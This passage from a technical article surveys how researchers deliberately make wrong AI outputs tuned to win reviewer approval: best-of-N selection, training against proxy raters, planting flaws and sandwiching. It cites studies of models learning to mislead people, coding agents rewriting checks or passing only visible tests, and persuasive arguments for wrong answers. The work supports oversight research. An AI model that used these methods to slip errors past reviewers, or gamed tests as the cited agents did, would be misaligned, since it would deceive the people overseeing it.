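# Making flawed AI outputs that are optimized for approval, to test whether people catch them

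## What an approval-optimized error is and why experiments need one

In much of the human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a person reviews an answer, program or plan produced by an AI system and decides whether to accept it. An approval-optimized error is a wrong output that arose because the process behind it favoured whatever reviewers accept. Researchers produce such errors on purpose and show them to people to measure how often people catch them. This work is part of scalable oversight, a field of AI safety research on how to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors.

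Suppose a person must accept or reject a plan for a city's power grid, or for two years of laboratory research, written by an AI system that plans better than any human expert. The reviewer cannot draw up a better plan for comparison, may not be able to follow some of the steps, and may learn only years later that the plan was bad. Before relying on such reviewers, we would want to know how many bad plans they accept. But no superhuman planner is available for the test, and even if one were, experimenters would struggle to tell its bad plans from its good ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes the same obstacle in AI safety research, where researchers can currently test their methods reliably only on models weaker than humans, and those methods may not carry over to stronger ones. Experimenters therefore need substitutes for the planner's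 flaws to show to reviewers.

Ordinary mistakes are the simplest substitute to obtain, but they may well be too easy to catch. Developers train models on human ratings, which makes highly rated outputs more likely. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which reviewers notice 80 and miss 20. Training on their verdicts removes 70 of the noticed errors and none of the missed ones, since nobody marked those down. The model now makes 30 errors, and reviewers miss 20 of them. Their false approval rate (the share of wrong outputs that they accept as correct) has risen from 20% to 67%, although the model has improved and the reviewers are as careful as before. Bowkis and colleagues expect this pattern in research written by AI agents, with mistakes concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Training can also add errors when raters prefer a wrong answer with a good argument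 to an honest admission of failure.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues compared the two sorts of error on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained a copy of a small programming model to score well on an automatic imitation of human judgement. Reviewers had ten minutes for each program and could run it. On problems that both models got wrong, the reviewers approved 29.6% of the original model's programs and 47.9% of the trained copy's. The copy was hardly better at solving the problems. Models of that size are now far behind the best, so these percentages can't be applied to present systems. But more capable models can still pass a check without being right. In *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues gave much stronger coding agents one set of tests to work with and withheld another. Every agent passed nearly all the tests it could see, but one of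 them, Claude Code, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the withheld tests. No human reviewers took part, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the faulty programs a person would have accepted.

### The two conditions

An approval-optimized error is an output that meets two conditions. First, it is wrong according to the reference label, which is the experimenter's own verdict, drawn from a better source than the reviewer. Second, the process that produced it favoured it because a reviewer or a judge (a model or rule that scores outputs in place of a human reviewer) accepts it. That means the process would have been less likely to produce or keep the output if the judge had given it a low score.

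A natural error, a mistake that a model makes in ordinary use, meets only the first condition. So does a planted flaw, one that a person or a model put into an output on purpose, if nobody has tested it on a judge. The planter's intention to make a flaw subtle is weak evidence that it is hard to catch. How often people catch planted flaws depends heavily on which flaws were planted. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts checked ratings that contained planted errors of known size. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. The experimenters could have changed the overall catch rate a lot just by planting more errors of one size.

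Natural and approval-optimized errors overlap more than the definition suggests, because training a chat model on human ratings partly optimizes even its everyday mistakes for approval. An experimenter who wants a clean comparison therefore needs the model from before that training, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

The output alone also can't show whether an error meets the second condition. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating by coding agents, sorts programs by their test results. Programs that pass every test count as correct, those that fail a visible test count as honest failures, and those that pass the visible tests but fail a hidden one count as potential cheating. The cheating is only "potential" because an honest mistake on an unusual input gives the same test results. When *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) moved to ordinary coding problems,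 it used a model to look for firmer evidence of cheating, such as values copied from the visible tests. For approval-optimized errors, the more direct evidence is a record of what the judge scored and what the experimenters did with the scores.

### One objective, pursued in different ways

The methods for making such errors share an objective: maximize approval subject to being wrong. In symbols, let y be an output, let A(y) be its approval (a judge's score, say, or the probability that a reviewer accepts it), and let C(y) be 1 if the reference label counts y as correct and 0 if it counts y as wrong. The experimenter then wants to

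maximize A(y) subject to C(y) = 0.

The methods differ in how they secure the constraint and in what they vary to raise approval.

| Method | How the output comes to be wrong | How approval enters |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting natural errors | The experimenter samples a model and keeps the wrong outputs | It does not enter |
| Best-of-N selection | The experimenter discards the correct outputs among N samples | The experimenter searches the rest for the judge's favourite; the model stays fixed |
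| Training against a proxy rater (a judge built to imitate human ratings) | Training does not enforce it; the experimenter picks out wrong outputs afterwards | Training changes the model so that its outputs score higher |
| Training to be wrong and convincing | The reward pays for wrongness | The same reward pays for approval |
| Planting flaws | The planter puts the flaw in | It enters only if someone tests several versions on a judge and keeps those that pass |

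Training a model to be wrong and convincing requires a softer form of the objective, because the experimenter can't simply discard the model's correct outputs during training. The experimenter can instead reward A(y) − λC(y), where λ sets how heavily correct answers are penalized. At λ = 0, this is plain training for approval. As λ rises, the reward increasingly favors wrong answers that still win approval. At a very high λ, the penalty outweighs approval and the model may learn to make errors that anybody would spot, so the useful values lie in between.

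*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* implements this idea in a simplified form of the word game Codenames, with a language model giving the clues. The model's reward rose with the score from a flawed overseer and fell with the score from a faultless one. Where the two overseers agreed, the adversarial part of the reward had no effect. The experimenters optimized this objective both by training the model and by best-of-N search over possible clues. The experiment shows how to specify and optimize such an objective, but it didn't include human reviewers, since all the overseers were short computer programs.

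### How experimenters know that an output is wrong

All of these methods need the function C, which has to come from a more reliable source than the reviewer. The experimenter needs to know only that an output is wrong, not what the right output would have been. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses this difference to evaluate AI systems. A specialist who cannot answer a question outside their narrow field can often still say that a particular option is definitely wrong.

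Answer keys and hidden tests are the most common source of labels. In one task, Wen and colleagues used questions about passages of about 5,000 words, and three to five readers with no time limit had settled the answers. Their programming problems have an average of 34 tests each, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all of them. A hidden test is a fair basis for a label only if it checks nothing beyond what the task required. Zhao and colleagues designed their tests with this in mind. In a task to build a database, the visible tests try each kind of query separately, while the hidden tests combine them in a single query, as the written specification says users will. A reference program passes every test in both sets, which shows that the hidden tests can be passed.

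In a few tasks, outputs can be labeled exactly. Khalifa and colleagues had models combine given numbers to reach a target number, and left the file with the checking code editable. A solution is approved if it passes the check, and correct if its arithmetic gives the target. A few lines of code that the model can't access can verify the arithmetic. The researchers had another model write about 16,000 solutions as training material and kept those that passed the check, with no other filter. About 1.2% of the solutions they kept were wrong and had passed because the model cheated, for instance by rewriting the check.

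Many tasks, including most planning tasks, have no answer key. The experimenter can then have several experts label each output without a time limit, which is more effort than anyone would put into routine review. Wen and colleagues describe this as the usual way to establish correctness and note that it costs too much for large-scale training or evaluation. An experiment on reviewers needs far fewer labels than a training run; Wen and colleagues used 250 questions for each task. The approach assumes that more effort would reveal the flaw, which becomes doubtful as the capability gap between the model and the experts grows.

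Alternatively, the experimenter can keep the label and limit what the reviewer knows, for example by showing the reviewer a passage for only three minutes when the people who wrote the answer key had no time limit. For plans, the experimenter can take a past decision, give the model and the reviewer only what people knew at the time, and withhold the outcome, which serves as the label. Bowkis and colleagues propose something similar with completed research projects, provided the results appeared after the model's training data ends, because the model might otherwise remember them. An outcome is a noisier label than a test because a plan's success depends partly on luck.

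Experimenters can also choose a flaw that leaves a trace. They design the task so that the bad action has a definite effect, such as access to a forbidden file, which software can record even when no reviewer notices it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) offers a general framework for building such tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the approach to command-line work, leaving solutions or tests where an agent can find them, as if by accident. Every recorded access is real, but an agent can cheat in other ways that leave no record, so the measured rates are lower bounds. This matters little for making stimuli, because the experimenter needs some outputs that are certainly bad but doesn't need to find them all. A more serious concern is that the recorded action may be much easier or harder to get past a reviewer than the harm it stands for. The catch rate would then be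 a poor measure of how well reviewers catch that harm.

Contradiction can supply a label when no other source can. Experimenters train two copies of a model separately, each to win the reviewer's approval, and reward them for giving answers that cannot both be true. If the reviewer approves both, experimenters know that at least one approved answer is wrong without having to find out which. This exposes a flaw in the review process, but the method is awkward for making stimuli because experimenters can't tell which answer to count as the error. It also misses any mistake that training for the reviewer's approval leads both copies to make.

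### Sandwiching

Several of these labels depend on somebody knowing more than the reviewer. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a setting that includes such people and named it sandwiching. The researcher picks a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group then tries to get good work out of the model without the other group's help. In one of Cotra's examples, software engineers train a model to write short functions, and people who cannot program try to match the result. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of scalable oversight, identifies work by Irving and Askell (2019) as a forerunner of the idea.

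*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experiment on this plan. In the plan, non-experts understand the task and act in good faith but lack some knowledge or skill they would need to supervise the model alone, and at the end experts judge how well they did. The experiment used existing answer keys instead of experts. One task used exam questions on specialized subjects, and the other used questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, with a five-minute limit.

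The arrangement fails if a reviewer knows too much. In each task, one of the five participants did far better than the rest without the model's help, scoring 84% against 57% on the exam questions and 89% against 49% on the story. Bowman and colleagues left both out of the results because they had too little to learn from the model. The upper layer can also fail, because each gain in the models' ability shrinks the set of tasks on which experts still know better. The experimenter must then find rarer experts or put the reviewer at a greater disadvantage. Researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert has an idea for a piece of software but can neither spell it out fully nor verify the product document that the model writes from it.

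Sandwiching supplies the reference label and so meets the first of the two conditions, but it does not by itself meet the second. A plain sandwiching experiment does not push the model toward mistakes that people will approve, so a group of non-experts may do well because the mistakes were easy to see. To learn how the group would handle errors that fit its blind spots, the experimenter has to add pressure for approval. Some researchers argue that a review process that withstands this pressure has been shown to be adequate for that model and task.

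### A programming example

To illustrate the differences, suppose a model must write a function that takes a list of integers, at least two of them different, and returns the second-largest distinct value. The reviewer can see one test, which checks that the function returns 6 for [4, 9, 6, 1]. The experimenter also has a hidden test, which checks that it returns 0 for [3, 3, 0, −2, −5], since the repeated 3 counts only once. Each of the four programs below fails the hidden test.

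**A natural error.** When sampled once, the model writes `return sorted(xs)[1]`, which sorts the numbers in ascending order and returns the second smallest. It returns 4 on the visible test, so any reviewer who runs the test will reject it. Some natural errors would pass the visible test, but the sampling doesn't favour them.

An experimenter can optimize an error for approval by selection alone, without changing the model. The experimenter draws 50 programs, discards those that pass the hidden test, and has a judge score the rest for how correct they look. The highest-scoring program is `return sorted(xs)[-2]`, the second item from the end of the sorted list. It returns 6 on the visible test, and it reads almost like a translation of the task into code. On the hidden test, it wrongly returns 3 because the sorted list there ends in two 3s.

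**A trained error.** Now the experimenter trains the model, with a reward for every program that passes simple tests like the visible one. After a while it might write this:

```
a = b = None
for x in xs:
    if a is None or x > a:
        a, b = x, a
    elif x < a and (not b or x > b):
        b = x
return b
```

The variable `a` holds the largest value so far and `b` the second largest. The program passes the visible test. It also handles a repeated maximum, such as [5, 5, 4], which is the first edge case a careful reviewer would try. The bug is in `not b`, which is true both when `b` is empty and when `b` is zero. On the hidden test, `b` reaches the correct answer, 0, but the program treats it as empty and overwrites it with −2. Wen and colleagues saw a similar change in real programs. After training, the model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and could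 pass all three to five tests that a reviewer wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. Also rewarding the model for failing the hidden test would push it towards such programs more directly.

To plant a flaw, a person starts with a correct solution, `return sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, in which `set` removes the repeats, and changes it to `return sorted({abs(x) for x in xs})[-2]`. The new version drops the minus signs. It passes the visible test and returns 3 on the hidden one, but a reviewer who reads the line may well ask why `abs` is there.

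The same person could instead have deleted `set` from the correct solution, producing `return sorted(xs)[-2]`, which is identical to the selected error. Reviewers would find the two copies equally hard to fault. But before any reviewer sees them, the experimenter has a judge's score suggesting that the selected copy is hard to catch, and only the planter's opinion about the planted one. To get a judge's evidence for planted errors too, someone would have to try several such edits on a judge and keep the ones that pass.

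## Choosing the most convincing wrong output from many

For best-of-N selection, the experimenter needs a model to sample from, a reference label for each sample and a judge to rank them. For each question, the procedure is:

1. Sample outputs from the model, with enough randomness that they differ from one another.
2. Check each output against the reference label, discard the correct ones, and keep sampling until N wrong outputs remain.
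3. Have the judge score each of the N for how likely a reviewer is to accept it.
4. Show reviewers the output with the highest score.

Step 2 fixes N, the number of wrong outputs per question. If it fixed the number of samples at 16 instead, and the model erred a quarter of the time, the judge would have four wrong outputs to compare on average, and sometimes none. It would have the most wrong outputs on the hardest questions, so selection would be strongest there. Fixing N avoids this but requires more sampling. If a share p of the model's outputs is wrong, collecting N wrong ones takes N/p samples on average, or 160 samples for 16 errors when p is 0.1.

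In step 3, the judge should see only what the reviewer will see. A judge that could read the hidden tests would mark down the very errors a reviewer cannot notice.

The procedure also provides a comparison that requires no additional outputs. A wrong output picked at random from the same N answers the same question and comes from the same model, so it differs from the winner only in that it wasn't chosen for being convincing. If reviewers accept more of the winners than of the random picks, selection caused the difference.

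### Why the correct outputs have to go first

Skipping the filter and showing reviewers the judge's favourite would be simpler, but it would leave fewer errors to show them, because a judge with any skill tends to score correct outputs higher. Suppose half of a model's outputs are wrong, and the judge ranks a correct output above a wrong one 80% of the time. If the judge chooses between two samples, both will be wrong in 25% of cases. In another 50%, one will be wrong, and the judge will pick it a fifth of the time, which adds 10%. Best-of-2 selection therefore returns a wrong output in 35% of cases, down from 50% without selection. Choosing from more samples would lower the figure further.

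A poor judge can have the opposite effect, as Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate between AI models, found in 2026. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged whether each solution was correct, and the probability it gave to "yes" was the solution's score. The group compared picking one solution at random with picking the highest-scoring of several, up to 20. As the number of candidates grew, the average score of the chosen solutions to programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench rose while their accuracy fell. On the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points. The sizes of these effects are uncertain, because the experiment covered only 28 questions, ten of them on programming, and the group had picked questions that Sonnet 4.6 usually got wrong. But the solver and the judge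 were the same for both kinds of question, which suggests that an experimenter can't tell in advance whether unfiltered selection will raise or lower accuracy.

In one of the programming problems, a random walker starts at the centre of a star-shaped tree with *a* arms, each *m* steps long, and the program must return the expected number of steps until the walker has visited every point. Sonnet 4.6 wrote a program that returns *am*(*am* + *a* − 1). This gives the correct answer of 20 for the example in the problem statement, which has two arms of length two, and it is correct for any tree with one arm. A reviewer who tried only those cases would find nothing wrong. But for two arms of length one, the program returns 6. The true answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to reach the first tip and then four on average to reach the other.

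The experimenter could also filter after selection, by running best-of-N on all the samples and keeping only the questions where the winner is wrong. These wrong answers are attractive as stimuli because each outscored every correct answer sampled for its question. But they come only from questions on which the judge failed, and people may well fail on those questions too. A high false approval rate could then reflect the choice of questions more than the choice of outputs. Filtering out correct answers first gives a stimulus for nearly every question, including those where the correct answer looks better than any error.

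A softer filter is possible where labels are expensive. The experimenter takes two judges, a weak one that stands in for the reviewer and a strong one that is better at telling right from wrong, and selects the output that maximizes

(1 − ε) × weak score − ε × strong score.

With a small ε, the weak judge decides most cases, and the strong judge tips near-ties towards the output it scores lower. This is the penalized objective A(y) − λC(y) with the strong judge's score in place of the label. In trials on mathematics problems, a small ε removed a large share of the correct answers before the weak score dropped much. The weak judge evidently scores many outputs almost equally, and some of them are wrong. Even without the penalty, selecting with a weak judge of mathematical reasoning often raised accuracy at first and lowered it once N grew large. The strong judge also makes mistakes, so the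 experimenter still has to check the label of every output that goes to reviewers, but this takes one label per question instead of N/p.

### How strong the selection is

The mathematics of best-of-N depends only on how the judge ranks the outputs. Take a pool of M outputs without ties, and give the worst rank 1 and the best rank M. Draw N times from the pool, with replacement, and keep the highest-ranked draw. The result has rank k or lower only if all N draws do, which has probability (k/M)^N. The probability that the result has exactly rank k is therefore

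(k/M)^N − ((k − 1)/M)^N.

A single random draw from a pool of 50 outputs returns the top output 2% of the time and one of the top five 10% of the time. For best-of-16, these figures rise to 28% and 81%. Arcadia Alignment used this formula to study different strengths of selection without drawing new samples for each. An experimenter who has collected 50 wrong outputs for a question can also pick stimuli at N = 1, 4 and 16 from the same pool and see whether the false approval rate rises. When N is close to the size of the pool, however, the result depends heavily on the few top outputs.

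To compare selection with other methods, researchers measure how far it moves the distribution of outputs. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how many times more likely an output has become, where the average runs over outputs of the new process. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. For best-of-N, let u be the share of the pool that an output outranks. For a random output, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After selection, its density is N·u^(N−1), so an output at position u has become N·u^(N−1) times more likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor gives

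ln N + (N − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln N − (N − 1)/N,

because the average of ln u after selection is −1/N. At N = 16, the distance is 1.84 nats.

Many papers treated this formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most make the better one certain, which doubles its probability, so the distance never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when the N outputs are unlikely to include duplicates, which is usually the case for programs and long arguments. One-word answers are often duplicated, so the formula can greatly overstate the strength of the selection.

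The filter moves the distribution too. Keeping only the wrong outputs, a share p of the total, makes each of them 1/p times more likely, which adds ln(1/p) nats. The total distance from the model's ordinary behaviour is then

ln(1/p) + ln N − (N − 1)/N,

where N counts wrong outputs only. For a model that is wrong half the time, best-of-16 gives 0.69 + 1.84 = 2.53 nats. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, the total is 6.44 nats, although the judge has done no more work than before. The extra distance reflects only how rare the model's errors are. The optimization pressure towards approval is the part that depends on N, and an experimenter who reported the total would credit a more accurate model with more persuasive errors.

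### How much approval it gains

Distance shows how hard the experimenter selected, but the selected errors may still be no more convincing to people. That depends on how well the judge's scores track human approval among the wrong outputs for the same question. Let S be the judge's score and A the approval, each measured in standard deviations from its average for the question, and suppose that the two are jointly normal with correlation r. Outputs with score s then have an average approval of rs. The winner's score is the highest of N draws from a normal distribution, and if m_N is the expected value of that maximum, the expected gain in approval is

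r × m_N.

For 16 draws, m_N is about 1.77, so a judge with r = 0.3 gains 0.53 standard deviations.

| N | Distance (nats) | m_N | Gain at r = 0.3 | Gain at r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 0.70 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.94 |

Suppose a reviewer accepts an output when their impression of it clears a fixed bar, and 30% of unselected errors clear it. If the judge's scores correlate at 0.3 with those impressions, best-of-16 raises this false approval rate to about 50%. With a correlation of 0.6, the rate would exceed 70%. The table also shows that a better judge helps more than a larger sample. Choosing from 1,000 wrong outputs per question with the weaker judge gains less than choosing from 16 with the stronger one.

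*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) partly tests the formula. A perfect judge has r = 1 and gains m_N, so an imperfect one should capture a share r of that gain. Landesberg took 5,000 questions that people had put to chatbots, with four answers to each, and compared a judge's choices with existing quality scores. GPT-5, the judge in the main test, had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the quality scores but captured only 21% of the gain that perfect selection would have brought over a random choice. Most of the overall correlation came from differences between questions, since some questions had better answers overall. Among answers to the same question, the correlation was 0.27. In a smaller test of five judges, the within-question correlations were 0.70, 0.47, 0.42, 0.27 and 0.23, and the judges captured 69%, 44%, 48%, 24% and 19% of the gain,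 respectively. These shares are close to the formula's predictions, at least for quality scores. Landesberg did not restrict the answers to wrong ones or measure whether people would accept them.

The distinction between overall and within-question correlation matters when an experimenter picks a judge. Landesberg found that adding one deliberately bad answer to each question raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 without making the judge any better at ranking the other four. Including correct outputs when testing a judge could mislead an experimenter in the same way. A judge that separates correct programs from wrong ones will score well on a mixture of both, but it may be unable to identify the most convincing wrong program, which is its only task after the filter.

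Ties also weaken selection, because choosing among tied outputs is no better than choosing at random. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of the pairs of answers to the same question had equal scores. Asking the judge to compare two answers directly reduced ties and raised the share of the gain captured in best-of-2 from 21% to 61%, though the test included some very easy pairs. In a stricter best-of-4 test with a limited budget, comparing every pair did worse than plain scoring. Using the probability that the judge assigns to a verdict, as Arcadia Alignment did, also reduces ties, because these probabilities are rarely exactly equal.

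All of this concerns answers from different models or from different instructions. Stimuli normally come from a single model, whose samples tend to be more alike. Landesberg tested a judge on single-model samples for 24 questions, using another model's ratings as the reference. The judge captured only 2% of the possible gain, despite an overall correlation of 0.70. The pilot is too small to prove much, but it is the closest case to what an experimenter would do here.

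An experimenter also cannot confirm a selection just by asking a second model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models used as judges with classifier-like models that return only a probability for each permitted verdict. On criteria with graded answers, the two kinds of judge agreed more with each other than with human labels. If an output was selected because of an error that both judges share, the second judge will approve it too, but a human reviewer may not. Tests on people are needed to establish whether a judge's scores predict human approval.

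### Selected arguments in front of people

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) showed people arguments picked by best-of-16 selection. Reviewers chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they had not read. In a consultancy, one model with access to the story argued for one of the answers, and in a debate, two copies of a model argued for opposite answers. The researchers assigned the answer each model argued for, so they knew which arguments supported a wrong one without having to filter the outputs. This method works for any question with a known wrong answer, but the flaw is in the conclusion, and the individual statements may all be true.

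In each of three rounds, the model wrote 16 drafts of its argument. The software removed the model's private notes and marked which quotations matched the story. GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models at the time, then read each draft as part of the transcript, without seeing the story, and chose the better-supported answer. The draft that led it to give the assigned answer the highest probability went into the transcript. In debates, where both sides wrote at the same time, a stock sentence stood in for the opponent's reply. The researchers limited the length of each argument because they found that model judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse. The same limit makes sense for stimuli, because selection may otherwise mostly return the longest error.

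When GPT-4-Turbo also acted as the final reviewer, selection helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones, and accuracy fell as the number of drafts rose. Khan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so their arguments for wrong answers had more room to improve. The models sometimes conceded when they had to argue for a wrong answer, so some of the gain may have come from discarding those drafts rather than from finding especially deceptive ones. The gains levelled off beyond 16 drafts, although the researchers had also made the sampling more random for the run with 32.

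In debates, stronger selection made GPT-4-Turbo more accurate as the final reviewer. Both sides became more persuasive, but the side with the correct answer benefited more. An experiment in which a person reviews one output on its own resembles a consultancy, so its results may not carry over to a review process in which somebody argues the other side.

In the human test, 21 reviewers made 953 judgements on 47 questions, and 161 of the judgements were wrong. The error rate was 22% in consultancies and 12% in debates. The 22% includes consultants who argued for the right answer. Reviewers did worse when the consultant argued for the wrong one, so the false approval rate was higher than 22%. The researchers read the transcripts of all the mistaken judgements. In 74% of those from consultancies, the reviewer had failed to draw out the key evidence. The consultant had quoted passages that fitted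 its answer and left out those that contradicted it. A reviewer who asks for contrary evidence and gets none cannot tell whether it doesn't exist or the consultant is withholding it.

These numbers show that people accept a fair share of selected errors, but not how much selection contributed. Every argument in the main test was selected as the best of 16, so there were no unselected arguments for comparison. Earlier trial rounds used less selection, but the researchers also changed the questions, and often the instructions or the model, from round to round.

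Another result from Khan and colleagues suggests that a model judge only imperfectly predicts what will persuade people. They used other models as judges to rate how persuasive their models were, on a scale like the one for chess players. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 scored 141, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 scored 79, and GPT-3.5 with best-of-16 scored −60. With human reviewers, GPT-4-Turbo was again clearly the most persuasive, but the other two had very similar results despite the wide gap between their ratings. The researchers conclude that people and language models differ in what persuades them.

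Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran consultancies and debates on nine tasks, including mathematics and programming, with weaker models in place of human reviewers. Best-of-N selection had little effect on their results. Their selection method may explain part of the difference from Khan and colleagues' results. According to Arcadia Alignment, Kenton and colleagues asked a model to pick the most persuasive argument, whereas Khan and colleagues scored each draft by its effect on a judge. Both experiments used models that are now far behind the best. Arcadia Alignment has since applied best-of-N to much stronger models, but without human reviewers.

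Its experiments do suggest how to adapt the method when reviewers have help. On the programming problems, accuracy no longer fell when the judge also read a critique of each solution by a second copy of Sonnet 4.6. So an error selected without a critic may be one that a critic would expose at once. If human reviewers will see critiques, the experimenter can generate several for each wrong output, take the judge's score after the most damaging one, and select the output with the highest such score. For each question, writing 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique took more than 52,000 calls to Sonnet 4.6 and cost about $500.

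### Errors that selection misses

Selection can only find errors that the model already makes. If one in 10,000 of a model's wrong outputs contains a particularly deceptive flaw, a sample of 16 wrong outputs has about a 0.16% chance of including it, and even a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance. A process that changes the model, such as training, can make such an error common. The experiment with the word game Codenames allows a direct comparison of selection and training. This limit is serious when testing whether people can catch a superhuman planner's flaws, because best-of-N finds the most convincing mistakes of the model being sampled, and a more capable system might make mistakes that this model would practically never produce.

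A larger N also selects more strongly for the judge's errors. With r = 0.3 and N = 16, the winner's score is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, but its approval is only 0.53 above. The rest of the high score comes from things that raise the judge's score but not the reviewer's approval. A judge's scores can also be arbitrary. For the solution with the star-shaped tree, the judge's probability that the program was correct was 0.59 after one critique. It was zero after another, because that critique included a case where the program fails. The counterexample was real, but the critique gave the correct answer as 4 when it is 5. The judge had apparently responded to a specific number without checking it.

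If score and approval are jointly normal, this noise only slows the gain, and a larger N always helps. In practice, score may stop predicting approval among the highest-scoring outputs, where those that exploit a quirk of the judge collect. A larger N could then select errors that the judge rates highly but people easily spot. A moderate N is safer unless the experimenter has tested several values on people.

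Finally, the winning output on one question has no influence on what the model writes for the next, so selection cannot develop a general strategy for getting past reviewers. Training can produce one, as Wen and colleagues saw with their programming model. Arcadia Alignment says best-of-N may differ from training in this way, since training might favour tricks that work on a judge whatever the question. Reviewers who see a series of selected errors are therefore seeing separate mistakes. Their catch rate does not show how well they would catch errors from a system that had learned one effective way of misleading them and used it every time, or whether they would eventually notice the pattern.

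## Training a model against a stand-in for human raters

Unlike best-of-N selection, reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model produces an output, a reward function scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use this procedure with human ratings to turn raw language models into chat assistants, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An experimenter can run the same procedure and then keep only the wrong outputs.

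The experimenter first collects human verdicts on a sample of outputs, or finds an existing collection. People can't score every output from a training run, so the experimenter uses the verdicts to build a proxy rater that imitates them. The model then trains on the proxy rater's scores. Afterwards, the experimenter samples the trained model on questions with reference labels and discards the correct outputs. The model from before training answers the same questions for comparison. The reward does not favor errors as such, so the remaining outputs contain errors that training failed to remove, along with any it encouraged because they looked right.

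### Three rewards that can come apart

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities. True correctness, C(y), comes from the reference label. Human approval, A(y), is the verdict of an individual reviewer with limited time. The training reward, T(y), is the proxy rater's score and the only one of the three that affects what the model learns. Disagreements among the three determine which errors the trained model makes. If they always agreed, training would make the model more accurate.

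| Reference label | Reviewer | Proxy rater | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepts | High score | More common; these are the errors the experimenter wants |
| Wrong | Rejects | High score | More common, but no use as stimuli because people catch them |
| Wrong | Accepts | Low score | Rarer, although people would have missed them |
| Correct | Rejects | Low score | Rarer, so the model loses right answers that look wrong |

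Models trained against a proxy rater are known to learn errors that only the proxy rater rewards. Wen and colleagues cite a model that learned to write summaries that scored well on an automatic measure of quality but were barely readable. People would reject such outputs at once. To mislead a reviewer, the model has to learn something that raises the training reward and also works on people, even though their verdicts aren't directly used in training. This is more likely when the proxy rater has the same weaknesses as the reviewers.

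### Designing the proxy rater

The stand-in is usually a language model trained on human verdicts. Wen and colleagues built two for questions about long texts. They trained one on 8,525 examples of human judgements on the same task, which Khan and colleagues had collected for their work on debate. They trained the other on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two models and pick the better answer. The first is closer to the reviewers' job, while the second is closer to what developers do when they train a general assistant.

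The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a proxy rater, so they studied how people review programs. Reviewers in a pilot study relied mostly on running the program. They used an average of 2.4 simple tests each, with no large numbers or long strings. The proxy rater therefore gives a program a reward of 1 if it passes the two simplest tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests are those that the most programs from the untrained model pass.

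This crude rule matched people rather well. Its scores correlated with reviewers' verdicts in the main experiment at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two reviewers' verdicts and 0.49 between true correctness and reviewers' verdicts. However, these figures mix correct and wrong programs, so, as with the judges in best-of-N selection, they don't show how well the rule predicts which *wrong* programs people accept.

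A learned proxy rater also needs enough data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that proxy raters trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. More recent models may need fewer. Combining several judges doesn't necessarily remove a weakness they share. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with other models as judges. The judges doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. A majority vote of five judges rejected almost all of those answers on the training questions, as did a single strict judge.

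### How far to let the model move

Left alone, training may push the model into strange outputs that happen to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In symbols, the training algorithm tries to maximize

average T(y) − β × D,

where D is the KL divergence from the starting model, the measure of distance used above for best-of-N, and β is the weight of the penalty. The ideal solution has a simple form. It multiplies the starting probability of each output y by exp(T(y)/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the reward is 1 for passing two tests and 0 for failing, each passing program becomes exp(1/β) times more likely relative to each failing one.

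Suppose 30% of a model's programs are correct, 20% are wrong but pass the two tests, and 50% fail them. Loosening the penalty changes the mixture as follows.

| β | Correct | Wrong, passes | Wrong, fails | Share of wrong programs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 20% | 50% | 29% |
| 1 | 44% | 29% | 27% | 52% |
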